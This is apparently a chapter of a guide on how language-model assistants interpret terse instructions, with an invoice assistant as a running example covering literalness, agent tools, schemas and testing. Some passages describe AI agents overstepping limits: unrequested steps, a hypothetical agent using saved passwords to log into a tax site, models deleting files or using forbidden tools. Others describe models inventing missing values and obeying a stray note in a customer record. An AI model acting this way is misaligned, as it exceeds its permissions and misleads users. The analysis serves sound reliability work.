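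The people in the experiment who answered questions also got recommendations that suited their preferences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a better recommendation. For a business, the two usually happen together anyway. If the assistant asks the consultant whether she charges VAT and she says yes, she may check the tax line less carefully afterwards, even though the assistant could still have applied the wrong rate or added tax to a price that already included it.

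## Do newer models read instructions literally or go beyond them?

The instruction suggested for the invoice tells the model to ask about tax and currency and "nothing else". If the software has no address for Acme, a model that takes those last two words literally won't ask for it, so the invoice will have a blank or invented address. A model that follows the developer's purpose, which was only to spare the consultant pointless questions, will ask.

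Developers can't assume that the next version of a model will interpret a short instruction the same way. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have described changes both toward following instructions more literally and toward going beyond them. At least one recent model can follow some instructions too literally and still do work nobody requested.

A model can follow instructions literally and still go beyond them, because literalness and scope are separate. Literalness is how closely a model sticks to the exact wording of an instruction, and scope is how much work it does, including work that no instruction mentions. An assistant could follow every line of its system prompt to the letter and still add a page on late fees, because no line forbids it.

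### What the developers report

In 2025, Anthropic told developers that it had trained its Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely than earlier ones. It said customers who liked how the older models went "above and beyond" might now have to ask for it. For example, "Create an analytics dashboard" would work better with an added sentence asking for as many relevant features as possible. If a user wrote "can you suggest some changes", the model would sometimes only suggest them, even if the user wanted them made.

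Later models follow instructions more precisely but still add things. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a general guide to its current models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files, add needless layers to a program and build in flexibility that nobody requested.

Opus 4.7 followed in April 2026. i-SCOOP's *How to prompt Claude Opus 4.7 for sharper, more predictable results*, a third-party guide, describes it as more literal, with tighter responses and less unsolicited information. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) emphasizes that it handles ambiguity better than Opus 4.6 and needs less direction. Both descriptions could be true, since a model can interpret unclear requests well and still follow clear ones literally.

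According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, the model doesn't apply an instruction for one item to others unless told to, and doesn't infer requests that the user didn't make. Anthropic regards this as an advantage for carefully tuned prompts and for software that needs predictable output. Developers who want an instruction to apply widely have to say where it applies, for example by writing that a format applies to every section.

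How literally a model follows instructions can depend on its settings. Opus 4.8 reads prompts most literally at lower effort levels, where it also does only what the user asked for. A business that lowers the effort setting to save money may therefore get less detailed invoices from the same prompt.

Anthropic warns that Opus 5 can instead add steps nobody requested or apply its own judgement about what the task should be. It suggests telling the model to deliver what the user asked for at the intended scope, and to check with the user only when different readings would lead to materially different work. If another approach seems better, the model should mention it in a sentence and continue with the original task.

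Anthropic has kept revising this advice. Its general guide listed literal instruction following for Claude Sonnet 5, and now lists "initiative and scope" among the ways Sonnet 5.5 differs from Sonnet 5. For the newer Claude Fable 5.2, the list includes approvals and caution that builds up.

OpenAI's *Model guidance* also describes GPT-5.5 as interpreting prompts "in a literal and thorough manner", and presents this as an improvement. It advises developers to define what counts as success and when the model should stop, and to keep words like "always" and "never" for rules without exceptions. For example, "Always add VAT" is a bad rule for accounting software, because a literal model will apply it to a consultant who isn't registered for VAT.

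For GPT-5.6, OpenAI emphasises inference instead. The model is better at working out the user's underlying goal and how much work the user wants, so developers often don't need to prescribe every step. They should still state hard constraints and when the model needs approval. GPT-6 Astra asks more questions than its predecessors and follows instructions more closely, including those in files it can read. OpenAI strongly recommends checking such files. In the accounting software, the model could treat a forgotten note in Acme's customer record that reads "add 20% VAT to everything" as an instruction.

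These descriptions show no trend towards or away from literal reading. They are also hard to compare, because the guides don't measure literalness and the companies may use words such as "literal" differently.

### One instruction with two correct readings

Neither reading an instruction literally nor going beyond it is always right. Suppose the assistant has drafted three invoices, for Acme and two other customers, each with tax at 20 per cent, and the consultant types "take the tax off the Acme one".

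A model like Opus 4.8, as Anthropic describes it, would remove the tax line only from Acme's invoice. That is correct if Acme is abroad and the tax doesn't apply to it. A model that looks for the purpose behind the request might infer that the consultant isn't registered for tax and remove the line from all three invoices. She needs that broader edit if she isn't registered, because the literal one leaves tax on two invoices that shouldn't have it. But if she is registered, the broader edit looks more helpful while removing tax she has to charge.

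A literal model's mistake is probably easier to find, because the model changed only what the user asked it to change. After asking for a change to Acme's invoice, she has no reason to reopen the other two, so she may miss any edits a less literal model made to them. But she may also miss tax lines that a literal model wrongly left in place, so literal reading protects her only if the other two invoices were right to begin with.

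A brief reason would make the instruction's scope clear. "Take the tax off the Acme one, they're in Norway" applies to one invoice, while "take the tax off the Acme one, I'm not registered" applies to all of them. Anthropic gives similar advice to developers. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that software will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. The explanation lets the model extend the rule to other things that can't be read aloud, and shows that the rule isn't needed for text nobody will hear.

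Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* likewise recommends telling the model what the larger task is, who it is for and what the result will let them do. The developer of accounting software can supply much of this context once, so that a user who types a six-word instruction doesn't have to.

### The reviewer that reports less

Anthropic's example of a literal reading comes from code review, in which a model looks for bugs in a program. Developers often tell the model to "only report high-severity issues" because earlier versions reported too many trivial ones. Opus 4.8 may investigate as thoroughly as earlier models but follow this instruction more faithfully, leaving out bugs it finds but considers minor. A team that counts reported bugs could therefore conclude that the new model is worse at finding them.

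For example, suppose a program has 20 bugs, five of them serious. The older model finds 12 bugs and reports most of them, regardless of any instructions about severity. The newer model finds 16, including all five serious ones, but misjudges one of those as minor and reports only the other four.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found | 12 | 16 |
| Bugs reported | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms reported | 5 | 0 |
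| Recall (share of all 20 bugs reported) | 50% | 20% |
| Precision (share of reports that are real bugs) | 67% | 100% |

If the team wanted only serious bugs, the newer model did almost what it should. It saved them five false alarms and a lot of reading. But it also left out a serious bug, and the team can't correct that misjudgement because nobody knows the model found anything. The older model gave some protection against its own misjudgements by not following the instruction.

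Anthropic attributes the lower recall to the customer's prompt and software. The company sells the model, so it benefits from this explanation, but a team can easily check it by running the same model on the same program with an instruction to report everything. If the missing bugs appear, the original wording caused the model to leave them out.

The recommended prompt asks for every finding, including doubtful and minor ones, with the model's confidence and estimated severity for each. A separate step then filters the findings before people see them. If the model has to find and filter bugs in one step, Anthropic advises a concrete threshold, such as any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour or a misleading result, instead of a word like "important".

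The accounting software might use a similar reviewer to check each draft invoice. If its prompt says "only flag serious problems", the model could decide that an unsupported tax line at the standard rate of 20 per cent isn't serious and let it through. The instruction "Flag every figure that is not in the request or the customer's records" leaves much less to the model's judgement.

Anthropic gives the same warning about review prompts for Opus 5, the model it says can widen a task. A developer who upgrades to Opus 5 may therefore have to loosen an instruction that the model follows too strictly and add another to keep it from doing too much.

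### Why a tuned prompt can fail on the next version

Developers usually correct the faults they can see. If a model adds advice to every invoice, they write a line against additions. The line remains in the system prompt after the model changes, and the next model may not have the fault. This is what two such lines might do:

| Line in the system prompt | With a model that tends to add things | With a model that reads literally |
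|---|---|---|
| "Include only what the user asked for." | A plain invoice without the advice | A page titled "Invoice" that repeats her words |
| "Fill in whatever a good invoice needs." | An invented tax rate, a late-fee policy and a covering email | An invoice completed from the details on file |

The developer could test each line thoroughly on one model and still get the opposite failure after an upgrade, because both lines are vague and work only by counteracting a particular model's tendencies.

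Anthropic's guides describe several instructions that can cause problems in newer models. Some developers wrote instructions such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." because their models used tools too rarely. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models, so the same words may make them use the tool too often. Telling Opus 5 to double-check its work makes it check too much, because it already checks unprompted. Files of detailed instructions that suited earlier models can lower the quality of Fable 5's output.

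Anthropic had to revise its own product for the same reason. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), an employee describes removing more than 80 per cent of the system prompt from Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. The old prompt instructed the model to write no comments in code by default, and never to write one longer than a short line. Older models wrote so many incorrect comments that the rule was worth having, although it was wrong for some complicated code. The new prompt instructs the model to write code that reads like the surrounding code.

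Anthropic found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations after the cut. This is useful evidence that many old rules had become unnecessary, but evaluations only detect changes in what they test. A business that deletes a rule because the model now behaves the same way without it is relying on a default that the next update may change, as Yang and colleagues found.

Judgement also can't replace every rule. "Match the consultant's earlier invoices" works for layout but not for tax if she has since deregistered. Anthropic advises against too many constraints but makes an exception for highly important areas, and the tax rule falls under that exception.

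OpenAI tells developers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new model family rather than a direct replacement for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. It recommends starting again with the smallest prompt that still does what the product needs, then tuning it on representative examples. Instructions written for older models may correct faults that GPT-5.5 doesn't have.

### When the assistant can send the invoice

So far, the worst outcome has been a bad document that the consultant could read before using it. An agent can also take actions, and the same misreading then has consequences outside the conversation.

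Access to tools also makes a previously harmless ambiguity matter. "Invoice Acme" can mean "prepare an invoice for Acme" or "send Acme a bill". An assistant that can only write text produces the same document either way, but one that can send email must choose whether to send the invoice, and a strictly literal reading gives it some reason to do so.

The unsupported 20 per cent tax line then has different effects depending on what the software lets the assistant do:

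| The assistant can | Effect of the wrong tax line |
|---|---|
| Write a draft | The consultant can delete the line before Acme sees it |
| Send the invoice | Acme receives a bill for 2,880, which she has to cancel and explain |
| Edit the ledger, her record of what is owed and paid | Her accounts show 480 of tax that she never had a right to charge |
| Chase late payments | Acme pays the correct 2,400 and gets reminders for the other 480 |

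By the last row, the error is harder to recognise, because anyone who checks the reminder against the ledger, or the ledger against the invoice, will find that they agree.

The last section's invented figures show how often a guess could cause trouble. If the errors are independent, the chance that the assumptions about tax, day rate, currency, due date and date of issue are all right is:

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.64

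About 36 per cent of invoices would therefore contain at least one wrong assumption, which may be tolerable in drafts but not in invoices that go straight to customers.

In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5*, an Anthropic employee writes that the model has to act on its best guess whenever it encounters something the user left unclear, and that more work may bring more such cases. A request like "Sort out this month's invoices" could easily require 20 guesses. If those guesses are independent and each is 95 per cent likely to be right, the chance of at least one error is 64 per cent.

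### Steps that nobody requested

An agent can also produce the right result in a way the user would not have chosen. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and described it as able to work on its own for longer than any earlier Claude model, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). Two days later, Willison (2026) described in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* how he had used it to fix a small fault in a web application, a horizontal scrollbar that shouldn't have been there. He had taken a screenshot of the scrollbar.

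Schneier and Raghavan list what the model did when Willison left it to find the cause of a fault. It opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot software, built a page to reproduce the fault and started a local web server to collect measurements. It found the bug, but Willison hadn't asked for any of these steps. He described the model as ready to use almost any trick it knew to reach its goal.

All of those steps served the job he had given it, and nothing in the account suggests that they caused damage. A good programmer might also build a test page to find a difficult bug. The case shows that a modest request can lead to much more activity than its wording suggests, but one person's experience with one fault isn't enough to tell how often Fable does this.

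The same persistence would be less welcome in the accounting software. Suppose the consultant's tax status isn't on file. The agent searches her email for an old registration letter and finds nothing. Without her permission, it then uses a saved password to log in to the tax authority's website and reads her status there. The invoice it writes is correct, so anyone who checked only the invoice would miss the problem.

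Schneier and Raghavan distinguish two kinds of error in their proposed coefficient. In a Dionysus error, the AI takes the request literally and produces a result the user never wanted, such as a coffee plantation for someone who asked for coffee. The name refers to the god who gave King Midas the golden touch he had asked for. In a golem error, the AI achieves the right result but does harm along the way, for example by breaking into an airline's database to book a seat. This error is named after the clay guardian of Jewish folklore that went too far. Their examples are imaginary, and they point out that one botched task can contain both errors.

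In their view, the behaviour is caused by the model together with its harness, the ordinary software that controls when the model runs and which tools it can use. The tax login requires both a persistent model and a harness that gives the model her saved passwords. A business could therefore see new behaviour after adding a tool, even if it keeps the same model and prompt.

Anthropic acknowledges that its models sometimes do things nobody requested. Its examples for Fable 5, drafting an email and making backup copies of code, are fairly harmless. Its more serious warning is that Opus 4.6, without guidance, might delete files, overwrite a project's shared history or post to outside services. Anthropic suggests telling that model to go ahead with local, reversible actions but to ask before doing anything destructive, hard to undo or visible to other people. Under that rule, the assistant can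 save a covering email to Acme as a draft but has to ask before sending it.

The Fable 5 guide also suggests instructing the model to report its assessment and stop before applying a fix when a user is only describing a problem or thinking aloud. If the consultant types "Acme's last invoice looks wrong", she may want an explanation before the assistant issues a replacement.

Some products restrict what the model can do, however it reads an instruction. Anthropic added a personal finance feature to Claude in November 2026 that, as MacRumors reported, can read a user's bank accounts but can't move money. If Claude misreads a request, it can still give bad advice, but it can't make a payment. Claude Duet, which Anthropic introduced in October 2026, has fewer limits. It connects to the user's apps, suggests things that need attention and completes tasks. When an agent starts a task itself, there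 may be no request to compare its actions with, so the business has to decide beforehand what the agent may do.

### What outsiders have measured

Nearly all the evidence about changes between versions comes from the companies that make the models. Their warnings deserve attention because they know their models well and have little reason to invent faults. But they write that a model "can occasionally" or "might" do something, without giving a rate. Their praise needs more caution. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 credits the model with staying in scope on business tasks, then later on the same page warns of unrequested actions. Without figures, a reader can't tell how often either happens.

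Independent measurements cover only parts of the problem. *AM-Bench* measured how often agents broke unstated constraints, but not how often they took extra actions. Schneier and Raghavan mention one study in which models under pressure used tools they had been explicitly told not to use. They wrote in July 2026 that no major benchmark measured the difference between what a user asks for and what the user means. No published comparison seems to give successive model versions the same short requests, with the same tools and settings, and count both what they omit and what they add.

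Microsoft's *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) comes closest to measuring unrequested changes to documents. It tests what happens when someone hands a document to an AI system for a long series of edits and rarely checks the result. The researchers discuss the study in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*.

The test, called DELEGATE-52, pairs each change to a document with another that should undo it. With the consultant's ledger, for example, a model might split the entries into one file per customer and then merge the files again. Any difference in content between the merged ledger and the original is damage. The test compares meaning, so a new font or layout wouldn't count as an error.

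Over 20 iterations, strong models lost roughly 19 to 34 per cent of a document's fidelity. A steady loss would be about 1 to 2 per cent per iteration, small enough to miss in a quick check. But the researchers describe the errors as sparse and consequential, so an average may be misleading. A model could edit a ledger correctly several times and then drop a payment. Python programs lost much less, under 1 per cent on average.

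Microsoft's researchers caution that DELEGATE-52 is a stress test and didn't measure whether the systems completed their tasks or satisfied users. Letting models run Python and work with files didn't eliminate the damage. But the test's harness was simpler than those in many commercial products, which may also have checks and human oversight that reduce the errors. The researchers don't regard the study as an argument against using AI at work. Microsoft sells AI assistants, so it has a reason to emphasize these limits, but they follow from the design of the test.

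The study also doesn't measure over-literal reading. It counts changes to a document without distinguishing accidental ones, such as a miscopied figure, from attempted improvements. The distinction matters because telling a model "Don't change anything I didn't mention" might discourage attempted improvements but can't prevent copying errors.

Such slips are more likely in a ledger if the model has to rewrite the whole document for each edit. If the software only lets the model submit a new entry, with a customer, a date and an amount, the model can still get that entry wrong, but it cannot alter the others.

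## Can a fixed output format prevent the failure?

If the accounting software accepts only a customer, a quantity and a price, the model has no field in which to write an essay on cash flow. A fixed format is much less effective at preventing the unsupported tax rate, and a badly designed form makes that error more likely.

Developers define the format with a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields an output must contain and the values each field can hold. They usually write schemas for JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields. In JSON, the consultant's request could become `{"customer": "Acme", "quantity": 3, "unit": "day", "unit_price": 800}`.

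### How software enforces a schema

A developer can put the schema in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. Constrained decoding is stricter because it limits which tokens the software can pick. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how the company's version works:

1. Before the model writes anything, the software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which sequences of characters are valid.
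2. After each token, the software uses the grammar to work out which tokens could come next.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token as usual.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give the rule as a formula. For a token that the grammar allows, it amounts to:

new probability = old probability / total old probability of all allowed tokens

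Suppose the model would begin its answer with "Invoicing" 50 per cent of the time, with "Here" 45 per cent of the time, and with the brace that opens a JSON object 5 per cent of the time. The grammar allows only the brace, so its probability becomes 0.05 / 0.05, or 1. Next, the grammar allows only the name of the first field. The model can't write even the first word of the essay. It also can't return a page that just repeats her words, because the quantity and the price have to be separate numbers.

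The guarantee has some exceptions. The output may not match the schema if the model refuses the request for safety reasons or reaches its length limit before finishing. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, Claude may also change the capitalisation of a value from a fixed list, so code should ignore case when comparing these values. Support for complicated schemas also varies. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six constrained decoding systems on about 10,000 real schemas and found gaps in what they could handle.

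Output that matches the schema can also contain padding. If the schema has a free-text field called "notes", the model can put all six bullet points about late fees there. Anthropic doesn't support limits on the length of a text field, so the simplest solution is to leave the field out.

### How a form can force an invention

The rescaling step causes trouble when the model's most likely answer is that it doesn't know. Suppose the model puts 70 per cent of its probability on "unknown" for the due date, but the schema accepts only a date. The numbers below are invented, and each answer counts as a single token.

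| Due date | Before the schema applies | Schema accepts only a date | Schema also accepts "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| In 30 days | 18% | 60% | 18% |
| In 14 days | 9% | 30% | 9% |
| Today | 3% | 10% | 3% |

Dividing 18 by the remaining 30 gives 60 per cent, so a date that had a low probability becomes the most likely output without any new information. The software receives a valid date but no indication that the other 70 per cent was removed.

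A fixed format can also cut off a qualification. Suppose that, writing freely, the model would answer the question about the tax rate with "0" 30 per cent of the time, "20" 20 per cent of the time, and "20 if registered, otherwise 0" the other 50 per cent. If the field accepts only a number, the model can still start with the token "20", as it would 70 per cent of the time, but it can't continue with "if". It therefore applies 20 per cent tax to 70 per cent of invoices, although a plain "20" was the least likely of the three answers.

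This happens because the software checks one token at a time. If it could discard whole answers that break the schema, "20" would appear in 0.2 / 0.5, or 40 per cent, of the invoices. Lee and colleagues explain that some newer methods can only approximate this result. Even a perfect version would remove "unknown" from a field that doesn't accept it.

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured how often models invent values in this situation. The study gave 13 models social media posts that showed the number of likes and replies but none of the replies themselves, and asked how people were reacting. The only correct answer is that there is no evidence. Usman kept the post and the question the same but asked for the answer in prose, in JSON with an option for missing evidence, or in JSON with a value required in every field. These are some of the rates of invention:

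| Model | Prose | JSON with an option for missing evidence | JSON with every field required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 provides the clearest evidence that a form can cause invention, because it almost never invented a reaction in prose. The evidence from the nine open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) is weaker. All nine invented an answer every time the fields were required, but eight also did so at least 82 per cent of the time in prose.

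Haiku scored 0 per cent because it explained in prose why it couldn't answer instead of following the schema. Opus did the same in 39 of 53 attempts. This was possible because the schema was only in the prompt. Constrained decoding would have prevented the prose replies.

A second test used support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. When GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, it invented one in all 20 cases, such as "frustrated". When it had to supply a quotation in a free-text field, it wrote that no quotation was available. So the riskiest field is one that requires a choice from a fixed list without an "unknown" option, such as a field for the consultant's tax status that accepts only "registered" or "not registered".

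Telling models not to guess may not help when the format has required fields. An instruction not to infer people's reactions cut invention in prose from 39 to 4 per cent, but it had no effect on four of six models when the fields were required. That part of the study used only ten attempts per model.

Usman's study used made-up items on two subjects, so the exact rates may not apply to invoices. But the models could fill in the support tickets correctly when they had the transcript, so they weren't just bad at the task.

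### Letting the model leave a field empty

The basic remedy is to allow an explicit "missing" value in every field that the request might not cover. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Structured outputs*, its system requires the model to return every field, but a field can accept null, JSON's value for "nothing", as well as text or a number.

*ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, distinguishes a null from a field missing from the output, because a null means that the source has no value, while a missing field may mean that the model overlooked one. A medical study, *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026), similarly records "unknown" separately from failed extraction. If the currency is null, the accounting software should check Acme's customer record. If extraction failed, nobody has yet established what the consultant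 typed.

Offering a null value for missing evidence doesn't ensure that the model will use it. In Usman's main test, GPT-5.5 always used the null, and Opus used it 91 per cent of the time. Usman also ran five small models under constrained decoding, with the null built into the grammar. They never used it in the three fields that described the invented reaction. Two of them used it a total of 12 times in the field for how controversial the post was, which shows that they could produce it. A business that runs a small model to save money should check whether the model uses the null before relying on it.

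*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) proposes a cross-check that calls the model twice, once to get the value of each field and once to list whatever values it finds in the document. If only the first call returns a value, the method gives that value lower confidence. For the invoice, the second call might list Acme, three days, consulting and 800 a day, but no due date. A due date from the first call would then get lower confidence.

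Anthropic allows at most 16 fields per request that accept more than one type, such as text or null. For schemas that are too complex, it suggests making fields required where possible and having Claude supply the default if there is always a reasonable one. That works for "day" as the unit, but for tax it would make the 20 per cent guess the default, so it is better to keep the schema short.

### A source for every value

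The form can also require the model to quote the words that support each value. For each item, *BatteryLake* (2026), a project that collects data on how batteries age, requires the field, its value or "not stated", a word-for-word quotation, the source document and a confidence score. The quotation has to appear in that document and support the value.

Code can easily test the first of these conditions. The medical study checks that each quotation occurs in the source, ignoring differences in capital letters and spacing. When the source is the consultant's request, "800/day" passes as the source of the price, but "VAT at 20 per cent" fails because she never typed it.

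The second condition is harder to check. The model could give a due date three days away and quote "3 days", which appears in the request but refers to the work rather than the due date. Requiring a quotation therefore catches details that have no basis in the request, but not every misreading. If the software shows "3 days" beside the due date, the consultant can spot the misreading more easily.

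The developer should put the quotation before the value in the schema. OpenAI generates fields in the schema's order, so the model writes the quotation before it chooses the value. Anthropic's built-in citations don't work with its JSON outputs, so a developer who uses Claude has to add these fields by hand.

Values from company records also need a source, but code should add it rather than the model. For example, the code that copies Acme's address from customer record 118 can store the record number with the address.

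### Dividing the invoice between the model and code

Much of an invoice requires no skill with language. Article 226 of the Council of the EU's *Council Directive 2006/112/EC* (2006) lists the details an invoice needs for VAT purposes in the EU. The main ones are below, with the best source for each and the consultant's figures, assuming she charges VAT at 20 per cent.

| Required detail | Where it comes from |
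|---|---|
| Date of issue | Code, from the calendar |
| Sequential invoice number | Code, from the last number in the series |
| The consultant's VAT number | Her company record |
| Acme's VAT number, in certain cases | Acme's customer record |
| Full names and addresses of both parties | The two records |
| Extent and nature of the services | Model, from "3 days consulting" |
| Date of the work, if known and different from the date of issue | Her time records, or the consultant herself |
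| Unit price without tax | Model, from "800/day", once it is clear that this excludes tax |
| Taxable amount | Code: 3 × 800 = 2,400 |
| VAT rate | Code, from her tax status and the type of service on record |
| Amount of VAT | Code: 2,400 × 0.20 = 480 |
| Special wording, such as "Reverse charge" | Code, from a rule that an accountant has approved |

Businesses in the United Kingdom follow British rules instead, and the Council of the EU's *Council Directive (EU) 2025/516* (2025) amends the EU directive, so a developer should use each country's current law. Acme also needs to know the currency, the due date and the account to pay, which the company and customer records can supply. If the consultant bills in a foreign currency, code may also have to convert the VAT amount into the national currency. The European Commission's *Requirements for paper and electronic invoices* (2011) covers this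 conversion.

The model's form can therefore be short:

- the type of request, either "new invoice" or "something else";
- the customer's name;
- the quantity and unit;
- a description of the work;
- the price per unit;
- whether that price includes tax, with "not stated" as an option;
- the currency, if the request gives one.

Given the instruction "invoice Acme 3 days consulting 800/day", the model should return "not stated" for whether the price includes tax and null for the currency. Code then looks up Acme, loads the records, does the arithmetic and puts the results into a fixed layout. If it finds two customers called Acme, or no tax status on file, the rule for asking about a missing field applies. If the consultant isn't registered for VAT, the code leaves out the tax lines and the total is 2,400.

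The form has no field for the tax rate, and the schema forbids extra fields, so the model cannot invent one. This is safer than a tax field that accepts null, because the model could still fill that field with a made-up rate. The tax line now depends on the company record, so if the record is out of date, every invoice will be wrong until someone corrects it.

Code should do the arithmetic, because a schema can require the total to be a number but can't ensure it is correct. OpenAI acknowledges that models can still make mistakes, including mathematical ones, inside a valid JSON object. Code should also assign the invoice number, and only when the consultant issues the invoice, so that discarded drafts don't leave gaps in the series.

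### How often are the values right?

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on filling in schemas from a source text. On 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.9 per cent of cases, but only 82.5 per cent of its values were right. The most accurate model, GLM-4.7, got 83.0 per cent of values right, and got every value right in only 52.6 per cent of records.

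Accuracy was much lower for longer and messier sources. The best model got 67.2 per cent of values right on text from scanned documents and 23.7 per cent on meeting transcripts. In one case, the transcript gave a product's target age as "15 to 35 years" and a model returned "25 to 35", an error no format check would catch. Enforcing the schema on the transcripts changed the accuracy of the values by only −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points for the three models tested both ways.

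These figures understate how well models would do in ordinary use, because the scoring marks "United States" as wrong if the expected answer is "American". The questions also often require combining facts from different passages. Copying "3" and "800" from a six-word request is much easier, although the benchmark didn't test requests that short.

Small error rates still add up, as they did for the assistant's guesses. If a model gets each of five values right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, about one invoice in 20 will have a mistake. The consultant should therefore check the invoice before it goes to Acme.

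### Does a fixed format make answers worse?

Researchers disagree about whether a required format makes models less accurate at the task itself. Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that it did. Lee and colleagues tested ten newer models on mathematics, science and logic questions, with and without a required format. All six open-weight models were less accurate on average with the format. The format significantly reduced accuracy in 72 of 144 comparisons and increased it in four.

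Most of the loss came from the instruction to use a format, which alone accounted for an average of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for constrained decoding. Three of the four closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format. Constrained decoding could still cause a large loss when the format was unfamiliar. When the software forced GPT-5.4-nano to answer in XML, an older alternative to JSON, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points because it often wrote a placeholder instead of solving the problem.

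Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that a fixed format does no harm while a model has capacity to spare but competes with reasoning when a problem is near the model's limit, so even the best models are not immune. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 per cent on hard mathematics problems with or without JSON, while Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7 to 52.5 per cent. On competition problems, Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent, but that is a difference of only seven problems out of 133, which is fairly weak evidence about the strongest models.

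Fan's results for Haiku 4.5 contradict those of Lee and colleagues, probably because the two papers used different forms. Lee and colleagues' form for mathematics had one field for the reasoning and another for the answer. Fan's also required a description of the problem, the known values, the approach and a check of each step. Fan attributes much of Haiku's drop to answers cut off by the length limit. Cutoffs can't be the only cause, because GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with room for longer answers.

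Other results don't fit either account well. Fan cites Yuan and colleagues (2026), who found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), constrained decoding helped weaker models, but one very large model, Hermes-4-405B, got 35.0 per cent of its first attempts right, down from 92.5 per cent in plain JSON. Since this result comes from a single model, the drop could be due to a fault in how the model and the decoder worked together.

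Both sides recommend letting the model work out the answer first and format it afterwards. When Lee and colleagues used a second call to reformat a free-form answer, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in two. The extra call roughly doubles the number of tokens. A model that reasons before it answers can do both steps in one call if the format isn't enforced on its reasoning. Anthropic, for example, doesn't apply the grammar that enforces the format to Claude's thinking.

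The dispute matters little for the consultant's invoice, because the model copies a few details and code does the calculations. It would matter more for a request like "invoice Acme for everything since the last bill, minus the half day I cancelled", where the model has to work out which days to bill before filling in the quantity.

### Requests that don't fit a form

Some requests need an answer in a different format. If the consultant types "how do I invoice a customer?" and the schema accepts only invoices, the model has to return an invoice. OpenAI warns that models may make up values when the input has nothing to do with the schema. This is why the form the model fills in starts with the type of request. If the model enters "something else", the software should ignore the other fields and send the request to an ordinary chat.

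Other requests, such as the message for Priya's leaving card, have no useful list of fields, and a strict format may make the writing worse. When Lee and colleagues asked for essays and other texts in LaTeX, a typesetting language, most models' quality scores fell, and removing the markup before grading didn't raise them much. An LLM judge gave the scores, though, and LaTeX is more intrusive than a single text field in JSON. Still, if the consultant wants a friendly email to go with the invoice, the software can have the model write it in a separate call without a schema.

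Requests that only partly fit the form are the hardest to handle. Suppose a user types "invoice Acme 3 days consulting 800/day, knock a bit off for the late start". The form has no field for a discount, so the model may record the first half correctly and drop the rest. The record looks complete, but Acme gets a bill for the full price.

The quotations can also help here, because code can remove every quoted phrase from the request. This leaves nothing important from the original request, but in this one it leaves the words "knock a bit off for the late start". The software can show them to the consultant beside the draft so that she can decide how much to take off.

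## How can a business test for it before release?

A short form and a check for leftover words should prevent many bad invoices, but the developer can't know how many without running the assistant on requests like the consultant's. The assistant can make more kinds of errors than anyone has time to test thoroughly, so the developer first has to decide which matter most.

### Which errors to test for first

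Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis for this. Reliability engineers developed the method in the late 1950s to study faults in military systems. A team lists the ways each part of a system can fail and the causes and effects of each failure. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) describes a common way to rank the results. The team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, multiplies the three ratings, and addresses the failure with the highest product first.

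The table below applies the method to the invoice assistant, with ratings from 1 to 5. The ratings are invented and assume that the assistant can send email. A frequency of 5 means the error occurs in more than one request in four, and 1 means fewer than one in 1,000. A 5 for detection means the consultant would almost never notice the error before it did harm. The last column shows the three ratings side by side as a code.

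| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Detection | Product | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds tax at an unsupported rate | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 | 444 |
| Leaves out a discount she asked for | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 | 423 |
| Sends the invoice when she wanted a draft | 5 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 514 |
| Puts advice about late fees in the document | 2 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 252 |
| Writes an essay instead of an invoice | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 241 |
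| Asks for something already on file | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 141 |
| Returns a page that repeats her words | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 211 |

If failures are ranked by their products, sending an invoice to Acme without her permission is no more urgent than giving some unwanted advice. Wheeler gives a similar example from the car industry's manual, where two faults that each affect one vehicle in three both get a product of 360. One is hazardous, but engineers might catch it before production. The other is a flaw in fit and finish that nobody can catch at the design stage.

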